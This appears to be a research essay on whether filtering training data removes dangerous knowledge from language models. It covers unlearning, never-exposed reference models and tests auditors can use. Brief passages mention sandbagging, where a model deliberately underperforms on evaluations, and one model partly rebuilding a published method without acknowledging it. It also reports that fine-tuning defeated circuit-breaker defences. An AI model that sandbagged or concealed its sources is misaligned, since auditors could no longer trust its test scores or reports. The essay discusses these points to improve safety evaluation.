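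Some of the shortfall in the 15 and 2 per cent figures came from difficulty in making an idea work, which knowing the idea would not have removed. The figures therefore don't measure only how much of a missing idea a model can reconstruct. Better-informed models also fell short. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, though its output did not acknowledge this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it could not match the original score.

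The test also covered only one method, and newer models have since replaced the two it used. Still, other studies found a similar weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to pursue the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions themselves, and the papers' authors rejected the results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, cut its research agents off from the internet because it suspected they had been relying on other people's work. None of these agents produced a fundamentally new method.

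Models do better when they get a score quickly. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mostly adjusted settings such as the length of training, while Fable introduced new ideas. This fits the pattern in mathematics, although a training method for language models is also a larger invention than a faster classifier.

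### Knowledge that has to come from experiments

Checks in laboratory science are usually slower than any of these. For example, a potter may want a particular colour of glaze. Chemistry explains why a glaze melts and which metals colour it, and a model could derive much of this from a textbook. But the result also depends on the clay, the thickness of the coat, the peak temperature, the time at that temperature and the speed of cooling. If each of these five factors has ten plausible values, there are $10^5 = 100{,}000$ combinations. If general chemistry narrows each to three, $3^5 = 243$ remain. Reasoning has then eliminated more than 99% of the combinations, but the potter still has to fire the kiln to choose among the rest, and each firing takes a day or more.

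A good experimenter would need far fewer than 243 firings, because each result helps them choose the next firing. Models are getting better at choosing experiments too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent has to measure how heat passes through an unknown material. The agent gets the result of one experiment and may design four more. It also has a simulator that may have errors it isn't told about, such as ignoring heat lost through the sides. When the simulator left out real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Some other Claude models recovered at their highest reasoning settings.

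These agents got the missing numbers from measurements, not by deduction. A model that can run experiments, or tell a person which ones to run, can therefore learn things that it couldn't get from its training data or by reasoning alone. Filtering only slows this process, because the model starts with less idea of what to try. Whether or not the training data was filtered, experiments on hazardous subjects still require materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chain of thought doesn't provide.

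### When the prompt supplies the answer

A model with a search tool can read what the filter removed, which is much easier than working it out. O'Brien and colleagues drew questions from biology abstracts that were meant to be hard for a non-expert alone but trivial for one who had the abstract. They report that the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract. With it, the filtered models scored almost as well as the unfiltered version, which may have kept a small lead by adding its own knowledge to what it read.

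The models in this test only had to find the answer in a passage, which is not reconstruction, although the result is sometimes taken as evidence that filtered models can work out what they are missing. The result shows that the filtered models could still understand the subject when they read about it. That ability is necessary for reconstruction but far from sufficient.

Many real cases fall between the two. A prompt can contain a paper that states the answer, several papers that together imply it, observations that existing theory fails to explain, or only a description of what the user wants. The less of the answer the prompt contains, the more the model has to work out. An agent that searches the web may encounter all of these situations in one session, and its final answer won't show how much it derived and how much it copied.

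If a model can search, its developer also has to defend against the dangerous material it might find. Wei said Anthropic had also tried filtering what its models found with tools, but that this gave too little assurance. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking stopped models trained on filtered data from answering, even with the abstract in the prompt. Fine-tuning the model and then giving it the abstract defeated every defence they tried.

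They see the same weakness as an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. The company could give its model access to a database of dual-use biology only when answering trusted users, so a single filtered model could serve both them and everyone else.

### Facts and skills

Whether filtering works probably depends on the kind of knowledge being removed. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced the answers of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Their method is related to the one later used to find indirect evidence for grammar rules. For factual questions, the most influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence the answers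 to every problem of a given type. These documents usually showed how to solve such problems, in formulas or code, and seldom contained the answer to the specific problem.

If that pattern holds more widely, a filter can remove a fact by catching fairly few documents. Removing the documents about one application of a problem-solving method would be less effective, because the model could still learn the method from documents on many other subjects. The study covered only simple mathematics and a sample of the training data, so it can't show how far the pattern extends to virology or software security. But its results fit a suggestion by O'Brien and colleagues that filtering works on precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small part of the training data. They contrast that knowledge with tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which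 need no precise knowledge and which filtering out toxic text has not reliably prevented.

Programming is mostly skill. To find a flaw in a program, someone has to follow what the code does and notice where its author assumed something that isn't always true. Any programmer who fixes errors practises this. A filter could remove some specific facts that help, such as the known weaknesses of a particular piece of software, but a model that companies want to use for programming would still need to be able to read code carefully.

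*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's account of the model's hacking ability, supports the same conclusion. Anthropic released the model only to selected organisations in April 2026. On a test of writing working attacks against part of the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181, while its predecessor Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, as the news site Claw Times reports. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and called the ability "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". The model's system card also records a large jump over Opus 4.6 on many tests, so hacking did not improve alone. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real advance in exploiting flaws, but a less clear practical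 gain in finding them.

Anthropic did not withhold text about computer security from Mythos Preview's training data. The model could have learned about known attacks during training and become better at using that knowledge as its general programming improved. Its results are evidence that skill transfers from ordinary code to security, but they leave open whether a model could rebuild the field without having been trained on text about it. Hacking attempts can also be checked quickly, like mathematics, because an attack either works or fails when the model runs it.

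Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closer to the missing experiment because the company removed security data from its training set. The model's hacking score dropped only slightly, which could be because skills transferred from ordinary programming or because the filter missed some of the security data. O'Brien thinks it is plausibly hard to remove attack skills without harming ordinary software engineering, but also expected biology to be hard before trying it.

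## What a never-exposed model does and does not prove

A model that fails a test may lack the knowledge, or it may have it and not show it. To tell these cases apart, researchers want at least one model that they can assume lacks the knowledge, and a never-exposed model is the obvious candidate. Machine unlearning researchers use such models to define success, so a method works if the resulting model matches one trained without the data.

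Auditors, who check models for dangerous abilities, need a model known to lack an ability to test their tools. A detector of hidden knowledge should raise no alarm on such a model. Auditors must also account for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) calls for methods that distinguish it from genuine incompetence. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) describes an audit of image classifiers with two reference models: a network retrained without one class of images, and an untrained network that shows how much an auditor could infer from low-level texture alone.

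### Retraining as the standard for forgetting

Research on unlearning grew out of European data protection law, which gives people the right to have their personal data erased. A company can delete a record from a database but has no straightforward way to delete it from a model's weights. It can instead train a new model without the record, an approach researchers often call the "gold standard". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) questions whether it deserves that name. Retraining a large model is very expensive, so most methods alter the existing model to try to get a result close to retraining.

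Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual definition. Let $A$ be the weights that come from training without the forget set (the data to remove), and $U$ the weights that the unlearning method produces. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so both are distributions over possible weights. The method succeeds if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

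$$\Pr[A \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same holds with $A$ and $U$ swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, nobody could tell from the weights which process had produced them.

This definition does not mention what the model can answer, but many researchers assume it cannot answer questions about the removed data. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), behaving like a retrained model means giving "uninformative or irrelevant" answers about that data. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) want an unlearned model to behave like a retrained one and to be unable to answer questions about the removed text. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers and concluded that complete retraining is generally infeasible for language models. They instead want the model to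 stop memorising the removed content and keep everything else. All of these goals agree with the original definition only if the retrained model cannot answer the questions.

### Answers about authors a model never met

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of unlearning in which a model retrained without the removed data can sometimes answer questions about it. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 200, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy only on the authors to be kept. This retrained model cannot have read about the missing authors in pretraining either, because they are fictitious.

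Maini and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred the right answer to several wrong ones. They then tested statistically whether the unlearned model's results could have come from the same distribution as the reference model's. The reference model has perfect "forget quality" by construction. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this measure.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, looked at what the reference model wrote. They used Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o judge whether each reply revealed specific information from the removed answer. They told GPT-4o to count a reply only if a model could not plausibly have written it without having seen the answer. GPT-4o judged that the model trained on all the authors revealed such information for 98.25 per cent of direct questions,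 and the reference model for 23.75 per cent. The reference model had not seen any of the answers, so by that criterion GPT-4o was wrong about its replies to almost a quarter of the questions.

Some of those replies were easy guesses. The reference model correctly answered that nobody had adapted Adib Jarrah's books for the screen, which is probably true of most invented authors. It also correctly named historical fiction as a second genre that Aysha Al-Hashim had tried, which is harder to guess. Kim and colleagues suspect that the removed authors resemble the remaining ones closely enough for the model to infer some of the answers. GPT-4 wrote all the biographies from one template, and a model trained on most of them may have learned what GPT-4 tends to invent. Maini and colleagues had noticed such patterns in a first draft of 50 authors. Most were born in the 1970s, and their book titles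 were full of "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues made the final set more varied by fixing details such as birthplace and genre in advance, but some patterns evidently remained.

Four unlearning methods based on fine-tuning reduced the rate on direct questions to between 0 and 8.5 per cent. On that measure alone, the fine-tuned models appeared to forget the authors more thoroughly than the reference model, which was never trained on them. But the reference model would hardly ever have produced the fine-tuned models' replies, and many of the fine-tuned models became incoherent.

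*Position* (2026), a paper on overuse of the term "machine unlearning", recommends comparing every unlearned model with an explicit reference model. If the reference has some ability, unlearning should not suppress it. This is reasonable for privacy, where the aim is to undo the influence of one person's data, but it is the wrong target for a developer worried about weapons. If the reference is a never-exposed model that can still do something dangerous, an unlearned model can match it and be just as dangerous.

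### Removing documents and removing a subject

Triantafillou and colleagues think the confusion comes from using one word for two aims. They use *untraining* to mean removing the influence of particular examples, and *unlearning* to mean removing a whole concept, including examples that weren't listed for removal. In their illustration, the forget set contains a star and two circles. A model retrained without them fails on the star but still recognises the circles, because its training data contains plenty of other circles.

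They use a memorisation score, due to the researcher Vitaly Feldman, to describe the difference. For an example $x$, the score is

$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[\text{right on } x \mid \text{trained with } x] - \Pr[\text{right on } x \mid \text{trained without } x].$$

A photo of a cat that someone has mislabelled "chair" scores high, because only a model trained on that photo would call it a chair, while an ordinary cat photo scores close to zero. The second term measures how well a never-exposed model does, and it can be above zero. The same subtraction for the removed TOFU authors as a group gives $98.25 - 23.75 = 74.5$ points, so training on them made a large difference but did not account for every right answer.

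A developer who wants to remove a hazardous concept from the training data has to decide which documents belong to it. Bogen and colleagues argue that there is often no good place to draw this line. Someone who wants a model that cannot draw Spiderman could remove every copyrighted picture and still leave photos of people dressed as him for Halloween. Removing everything about comics, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but would take out far more than intended. They make the same point about school chemistry.

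They also give the real case of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him recognisably because people had shared personal photos from places such as Disney World under those licences. As with the viral remains in Evo 2's training data, what to call these photos depends on how the target is defined. They are leakage if the target was the character, but adjacent data if it was only the copyrighted pictures.

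Bogen and colleagues reject a legal argument that uses a never-exposed model as proof. A company sued by an artist over a generated picture might train a second model without the artist's work. If that model produces something similar, the company might say that the artist's work did not cause the original picture. One of their reasons for rejecting this is that other copies or imitations may remain in the data. They also reject the reverse argument, that a very different picture proves the work was the cause, because two models trained on identical data can produce quite different outputs.

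That randomness also limits what we can conclude from one failure. A never-exposed model may miss a question that another model, trained on the same data in a different order, would answer correctly. For this reason, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) defines the ideal reference as the whole distribution of retrained models.

### Zero information about the missing documents

The formal argument for trusting a never-exposed model uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If $D_H$ is the sample of harmful documents and $\Theta$ the model's weights, then

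$$I(D_H; \Theta) = H(D_H) - H(D_H \mid \Theta).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about which documents are in the sample, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after inspecting the weights. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* proves that complete filtering makes the two terms equal and the mutual information zero. The proof assumes that the safe and harmful documents are independent samples. After complete filtering, the weights depend only on the safe sample and on random choices in training, so they are also independent of the harmful sample.

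A model can have zero mutual information with the withheld text and still know about the harmful subject, as the museum example shows. If the museum's Monday closing is treated as a fixed fact, the withheld pages can vary only in details such as wording and layout, and a model trained on the visitors' diaries learns nothing about those. The mutual information is then zero, although the model may well have worked out the closing day.

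Suppose someone does not know the closing day and considers all seven days equally likely. The pages and the diaries are then no longer independent, because both depend on the day. They can share up to $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits of mutual information, even if the filter has caught every page. The earlier figure of zero depends on treating the closing day as fixed, which leaves out the one thing the model might reconstruct. A withheld paper and a permitted textbook are related in the same way, because both describe the same physical world.

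If the theorem's assumptions hold, nobody can learn from the weights which harmful texts were in the sample or how they were phrased. But the permitted data can still help a model perform the harmful task. The same research shows that zero mutual information does not guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn what its developer withheld.

### Four hundred questions marked "absent"

Suppose an auditor has a never-exposed model and a test of 400 questions on the withheld subject, each with four options. The auditor wants examples of missing knowledge and labels all 400 answers "absent". The model then scores 34 per cent, which is 136 right answers. The earlier correction for chance gives

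$$k = \frac{0.34 - 0.25}{0.75} = 0.12,$$

so the model apparently knows about 48 of the answers. It guesses the other 352 and gets a quarter of them, 88, right by luck. Since luck varies, the true number of known answers could be anywhere from about 27 to 69.

The auditor tests a detector meant to show, from the model's internal activations, whether it knows an answer. Suppose the 48 are real knowledge and the detector works perfectly. It flags exactly those 48 questions, and the auditor, trusting the labels, records a false alarm rate of 12 per cent. If the auditor will accept only 5 per cent, they must make the detector less sensitive until it flags at most 20 questions. It then misses at least 28 of the 48 answers the model knows. An auditor who then uses this detector on a commercial model is likely to miss knowledge there too.

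Relabelling the questions by whether the model got them right would increase the number of wrong labels from 48 to 88. Only 48 of the 136 right answers reflect knowledge, so the other 88 would be wrongly marked "present".

The right correction depends on where the 48 answers came from, and the score is the same in every case:

| Source of the 48 answers | Claim that the model never saw the material | Label "absent" | Detector alarms on these 48 |
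|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | False for the leaked material | Wrong for 48 | Correct |
| Reconstruction | True | Wrong for 48 | Correct |
| Shortcuts | True | Right for all 400 | False |

Real scores probably reflect a mix of leakage, reconstruction and shortcuts. Errors from leakage probably cluster around whatever the missed documents discussed, and a better filter would reduce them. Errors from reconstruction would cluster around questions whose answers follow from permitted science. A better filter for the target documents wouldn't reduce these errors, and a stronger model might well increase them. If the model relied on shortcuts, such as picking the longest option, the auditor's labels were right and the questions need replacing.

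A test can also include questions that never belonged to the withheld subject. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a check of 128 questions from WMDP-Cyber, the computer security part of WMDP. The researchers judged that 20 of them tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. The model in the study, Gemma 2 9B, scored 58 per cent on the whole test before unlearning. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

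$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30.$$

An auditor who expected 25 per cent would conclude that the model still contained about 7 per cent of the hazardous answers, when it contained none. A model that contained none of them but got all 20 harmless questions right would score about 37 per cent, higher than the model in the invented example.

*SHRED* (2026) gives a related reason not to assume that removal brings scores down to chance. It took the longer words from each correct WMDP answer and searched for them in the texts that unlearning methods are supposed to make a model forget. It found at least one match for 92.9 per cent of the biology questions but only 46.1 per cent of the security questions. The check is crude, since a short answer may contain no long word and many of the matches were coincidences. Still, a substantial share of the questions seems to depend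 on knowledge that isn't in those texts, so a model could forget all of them and keep that knowledge.

### Where the label holds

Never-exposed models are still useful. If the filtering was complete, the model never saw the withheld documents, whatever its test scores. That may be enough for a data protection request. It also means that the weights hold no suppressed copy of those documents for an attacker to recover, as fine-tuning did with the circuit-broken models in the biology experiment.

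The label "absent" is also reliable for arbitrary facts, which do not follow from anything else in the training data. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model can output a particular phone number after its developer has removed every mention of it, because the model has learned the format from other numbers. But a random guess at a specific seven-digit number has a one in ten million chance of being right, and the model could not tell whether it was. The fictitious people in the TOFU dataset are a reason for some caution about calling a fact arbitrary. Their creators seeded many of the details at random, but the reference model still revealed more than expected.

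A test can strengthen the case that a model was never exposed if the model still scores at chance when given worked examples, room to reason and fine-tuning on the question format. However, a model that knows about 20 of the answers could still score exactly 25 per cent on a test of 400 four-option questions, so a longer test supports a stronger claim. The claim also applies only to questions like those in the test and to the elicitation methods the auditor tried.

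### Derivable facts, skills and stronger models

The record of what a developer removed is much weaker evidence when the facts follow from permitted knowledge. In the invented example, suppose 100 of the 400 answers are derivable and all 48 answers the model reconstructed come from this group. Nearly half of the labels in that group are then wrong, while the labels on the other 300 questions are all correct, so the overall error rate of 12 per cent describes neither group. An auditor would do better to label each question than the whole model.

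A never-exposed model is hard even to define for a skill. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities from their definition of unlearning, such as edge detection, which lets an image model find the outlines of objects. Such an ability may come from very many training examples, with no natural subset that could be removed to produce a never-exposed model. Finding flaws in software is probably similar, since a model learns it partly from ordinary code.

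Whether knowledge should be labelled "absent" depends on the model as well as its training data. Suppose that a small model scores 25 per cent on the auditor's test and a larger one, trained on exactly the same filtered documents, scores 34 per cent by reconstructing some of the missing knowledge. Neither model saw the withheld material, but 48 of the "absent" labels are wrong for the larger one. Researchers can usually afford to train only small never-exposed models. *Position* recommends using the strongest reasonable substitute when retraining is infeasible, and a small model may be the only one available. Relying on it to judge what a larger model lacks would underestimate the larger model's dangerous knowledge.

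A capable model that scores at chance may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Its filtered training data is a reason to think the failure is genuine only if the model could not have reconstructed the withheld knowledge, which is what the auditor was trying to find out.

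## How to test a never-exposed model for reconstructed knowledge

When a never-exposed model scores above chance, an auditor has to find out whether the extra points come from leakage, reconstruction or test-taking shortcuts. The auditor can use seven tests, each of which changes something that affects these explanations differently, such as the type of question, the training data or the help in the prompt. Most need the unfiltered twin, and some need new training runs.

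Suppose a developer withholds every document about the ferries on the fictional Lake Orrin, but leaves maps of the lake, the local boating rules and timetables for other ferries in the training data.

### Sorting the questions

The easiest test is to sort the questions into arbitrary facts, derivable facts and skills, and score each group separately. The name of the oldest ferry is arbitrary, because nothing else implies it. The minimum crossing time is derivable. A map shows that the lake is 6 kilometres wide and the rules limit boats to 12 kilometres an hour, so a crossing takes at least half an hour. Planning a day trip around a timetable is a skill, which a model can learn from timetables for anywhere.

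For each group, the auditor can calculate how much of the twin's margin the never-exposed model kept:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{never}} - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{twin}} - s_{\text{floor}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{floor}}$ is the score that a model without the knowledge would get, which is 25 per cent if it guesses at random among four options. Suppose the twin scores 85 per cent in every group, and the never-exposed model scores 25 per cent on arbitrary facts, 43 on derivable facts and 79 on skills. $R$ is then 0, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. The never-exposed model's average score of 49 per cent would not show these differences between groups.

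A score above the floor on arbitrary facts points to leakage or shortcuts, because the model had nothing to infer them from. But a fact may look arbitrary and still be guessable. If the operator names every ferry after a local bird, a model that has read about the lake's wildlife can make a good guess. Splitting the test into groups also makes each score less certain. With 400 questions in three equal groups, luck can move a group's score by about seven percentage points either way.

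Derivable questions are easier to interpret if the auditor knows exactly which steps they require. Qian and colleagues built their indirect questions from standard logical forms. One of these forms uses identity, the rule that if A and B are the same thing, whatever is true of A is true of B. Questions of this form can reveal knowledge that a filter missed because the documents used another name.

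### Supplying the premises

Another test shows whether the model can make the inference at all. The auditor asks for the minimum crossing time with no help, then with both premises in the prompt, then with only one of them, and finally with two irrelevant facts about the lake. The last version measures how much the score rises just because the prompt mentions the lake.

If the model succeeds only when both premises are in its prompt, it can do the reasoning but doesn't bring the premises together from memory. If it fails even then, reconstruction is less likely but still possible. In *Connecting the Dots*, for example, GPT-3.5 could identify disguised cities after fine-tuning on a set of documents, but not when those documents were in its prompt.

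Success can also mislead, because whoever chose the premises did much of the work.

### The re-derivation trial

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes a much stricter version of this test. Yang's aim is to find out whether models can discover scientific results or only recall them, but the design suits withheld knowledge equally well. It has four steps:

1. Choose a target result $T$, such as a moderately difficult theorem, and list its "forget-closure". This includes direct statements and proofs of $T$, paraphrases, equivalent formulations, the lemmas that lead to it and any chain of facts from which a model could reach it indirectly.
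2. Remove the whole forget-closure from a trained model by unlearning. Check the removal with paraphrased and indirect questions, with probes of the model's activations, and with a little fine-tuning to see whether the knowledge returns.
3. Give the model a set of permitted axioms and tools, and ask it to derive $T$.
4. Have an external check judge the answer. For a theorem, this is a proof-checking program, or "proof assistant", such as Lean or Isabelle. For an algorithm, it is a set of hidden tests.

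The trial produces a success rate, the results of the leakage checks, and a score on unrelated tasks that shows whether the unlearning damaged the model. A lucky guess or a shortcut is very unlikely to produce a valid proof, so the main doubt about a success is whether the model retained some of the forget-closure.

The definition of the forget-closure needs a limit that Yang doesn't specify. The experimenter can't remove everything that implies $T$, because that would include the axioms and leave the model with nothing to start from. The experimenter therefore has to decide which lemmas are close enough to $T$ to remove, and the difficulty of the trial depends on that choice. A student might be able to prove $T$ with only the last lemma missing, but even a professional might fail without a whole branch of mathematics. Repeating the trial with more and more lemmas removed, and reporting where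 the model stops succeeding, would be more informative than using a single cutoff.

Unlearning is also a weak way to carry out the second step. *Can Large Language Models Truly Forget Scientific Claims?* reports that existing methods fail to remove knowledge of scientific claims. Training a model from scratch on filtered data would avoid this problem, but not leakage.

### Twenty algorithms

Yang's paper reports no experiment, but Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, have since run a version with hidden tests. They used 20 well-known algorithms and three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they trained a copy of each model to stop revealing the algorithm, then gave that copy programming tasks that required it. One task was to find shortest paths within a stated running time, which describes Dijkstra's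 algorithm without naming it. The model could run code, and after a failed attempt it received feedback from another copy of itself. Its program had to pass every test within a time limit.

The researchers ran 128 trials per algorithm at each of three levels of help. These are the average success rates:

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
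|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Nine of the algorithms were never recovered by any model without hints. One was the Knuth–Morris–Pratt method for searching text, which Yang had suggested for a first trial. Another was Moore's voting method, which finds the majority item in a list by keeping a single running count. It is evidently hard to think of, even though it is very short and Qwen3-4B-Thinking got it right every time with step-by-step hints.

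Zhao and colleagues treat these rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because any knowledge that survived unlearning would help them. Some clearly did survive, because after supposedly unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, Gemma still revealed it in about a quarter of the checks and solved the shortest-path tasks 88 per cent of the time, up from 52 per cent before. The researchers also targeted only the algorithm, so they removed less than Yang's forget-closure.

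But this limit is uncertain, because unlearning can damage other abilities. When Gemma unlearned an algorithm for reversing a text transformation used in compression, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82 to 46 per cent. That damage may partly explain why it failed to recover the algorithm.

Detailed help can lower a model's test score. Before any unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded 44.5 per cent of the time on tasks that needed the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. With step-by-step hints, it succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that following a description leaves more room for error than recalling a known method.

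A model can apparently also fail to use a method it has learned because it lacks a cue, such as the method's name. When the researchers prevented models that had undergone no unlearning from writing the names of algorithms, success rates fell by 23 points on average. Part of that drop may come from blocking tokens the models also needed for ordinary reasoning, since their scores on the mathematics competition fell by 6 points.

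Nobody appears to have run the version with a proof assistant, or either version on a model trained from scratch without the target. Zhao and colleagues considered retraining but found it too expensive.

### Removing adjacent data in stages

If a model reconstructs withheld facts from adjacent data, removing that data should lower its score. To test this, the auditor trains a series of models with, for example, none, a quarter, half and all of the suspected adjacent data removed, and plots their scores. At each stage, the auditor also trains a control model with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed. The grammar-removal experiments used this kind of control, but they removed each type of evidence all at once.

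O'Brien and colleagues' two filters provide a rough two-point version of this test. The strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents in the final stage of training, but the two filtered models scored about the same on the shortcut-resistant questions, so the extra documents don't seem to explain why both beat chance. The comparison covers only that final stage, because the filters were identical for the rest of training.

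The curve can fall for reasons other than reconstruction. A guidebook to Lake Orrin might contain a map and, on the next page, a paragraph about the ferries that the filter missed, so removing the guidebook would remove a leak along with the adjacent data. The removals might also leave the model with too little information about lakes and boats to interpret the questions. The auditor can check for this second problem by putting the premises in the prompt again, since a model that still answers correctly can interpret the question.

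### What Lüshi-1840 revealed about its cutoff

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a small experiment of this kind that added text instead of removing it. Lüshi-1840 is a 983-million-parameter model trained on 12,262 Chinese books that Liu selected as written before 1840.

Dating errors let later text into the training data of an earlier version of the model. Liu had dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty and let his collected works through. When Liu gave that model the list of Qing emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, its most probable next character was the first character of the following reign's name. After Liu re-dated and cleaned the collection, that character fell to 203rd place.

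Liu then tested the new model on court annals compiled between 1914 and 1927, which describe events from 1645 to 1911 year by year. Let $h_M$ be the average number of bits the model needs to predict each character, and $h_R$ the same for a modern reference model. Dividing by $h_R$ allows for some passages being harder than others. Liu compared events after 1840 with events up to 1820:

$$\frac{h_M(\text{after 1840})\,/\,h_R(\text{after 1840})}{h_M(\text{to 1820})\,/\,h_R(\text{to 1820})} = \frac{1.326}{0.958} \approx 1.38$$

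For modern general-purpose models, the ratio was close to 1. So later events were much harder for Lüshi-1840 to predict, as expected if the cutoff had mostly worked.

To find out how far the training data caused this, Liu trained smaller models on different collections. One model, trained on the same text as Lüshi-1840, had a ratio of 1.33. Another was trained on that text plus later court records and other late books, which added only 2.7 per cent to its length, and had a ratio of 1.16. The two models performed almost identically on every decade before the 1820s, when the added records begin. Retraining the first model changed its ratio by only 0.005, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the gap.

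Closely matched comparisons between models are rare. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had people talk to talkie, a model trained on text from before 1930, and used GPT-5.5 as the control. They note that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff, and argue that asking a model what it knows, or telling it to stay in its period, can't establish that its knowledge stops at the cutoff.

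None of Liu's tests on the model, even the more careful ones, revealed the later text that remained in the cleaned collection, probably because a few stray books hardly change an average. Liu searched the collection itself for signs of late material that the cleaning rules had not used, and found 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic, Japanese editors' notes dated as late as 1928, and at least four whole books that were probably written after 1840.

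Another of Liu's tests shows how a model can beat chance without having seen the answer. Educated people in imperial China had a courtesy name as well as a given name. Lüshi-1840 picked the right courtesy name from four options for 82 per cent of people who died before 1800 and 35 per cent of those born in 1840 or later, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Courtesy names are often related in meaning to given names, so the model could sometimes work out which was more likely. This is a weak form of reconstruction, and an auditor who labelled courtesy names as arbitrary facts would have mistaken the above-chance score for leakage.

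### Planting invented facts

The auditor can remove much of this uncertainty by inventing the facts. Suppose the auditor makes up 300 facts about other lakes before training begins. The training data states 100 of them outright, contains only scattered hints of another 100, and contains nothing about the rest. Facts with no evidence at all give the floor, and openly stated facts show how well the model learns when it is told directly. If the model gets 12 per cent of the facts with no evidence right, 30 per cent of those with hints and 84 per cent of those stated outright, then

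$$R = \frac{30 - 12}{84 - 12} = 0.25.$$

Varying the number of hints would show how many the model needs to reconstruct the withheld knowledge. The design follows *Connecting the Dots*, except that the hints go into the original training data, so the model has to find them among billions of unrelated documents.

The facts with no evidence are essential, because invented facts are often easier to guess than the people who invent them expect. The fictitious authors that GPT-4 generated had enough in common for a model to guess details about some who were not in its training data. The test also measures a general ability and doesn't show what the model has reconstructed about the ferries. Hints written by a computer program are likely to be more consistent than those in real documents, which would make the model look better at inference than it is.

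### Tracing answers to documents

When a model gives a correct answer, the auditor can look for the training documents it came from. A text search can find documents that state the answer, and the influence estimates that Ruis and colleagues used can suggest documents that affected the answer without containing it. The answer probably leaked if the top document is a hotel brochure that lists the ferries by name, but reconstruction is more plausible if the top documents are maps and boating rules.

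The results of a text search depend heavily on the length of the match. Liu found that, for events up to 1820, 17 per cent of six-character sequences from the test annals also appeared in the training text, but only 0.3 per cent of 20-character sequences did. Short matches are mostly stock phrases, while a search for long matches misses anything reworded or translated. A document that influenced the model's answer may also have taught it only how to answer that type of question.

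Finding a leaked document in the training data doesn't rule out reconstruction, since the model might have reached the same answer without it. Settling this requires removing the document, retraining the model and asking the same question again, which is affordable for a small model but seldom for a large one.

### Comparing probes with an untrained model

If a linear probe finds information about the ferries in the model's activations, the auditor needs to know how much of it came from the probe's labelled examples. The auditor can test this by training the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. That network has learned nothing, but different words still produce different activations, which the probe can use.

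Suppose the probe has to tell true statements about the ferries from false ones, and it is right 62 per cent of the time on the random network, 74 per cent on the never-exposed model and 90 per cent on the twin. With the random network as the floor, $R$ is $12/28$, or about 0.43. An auditor who used 50 per cent as the floor instead would get 0.6.

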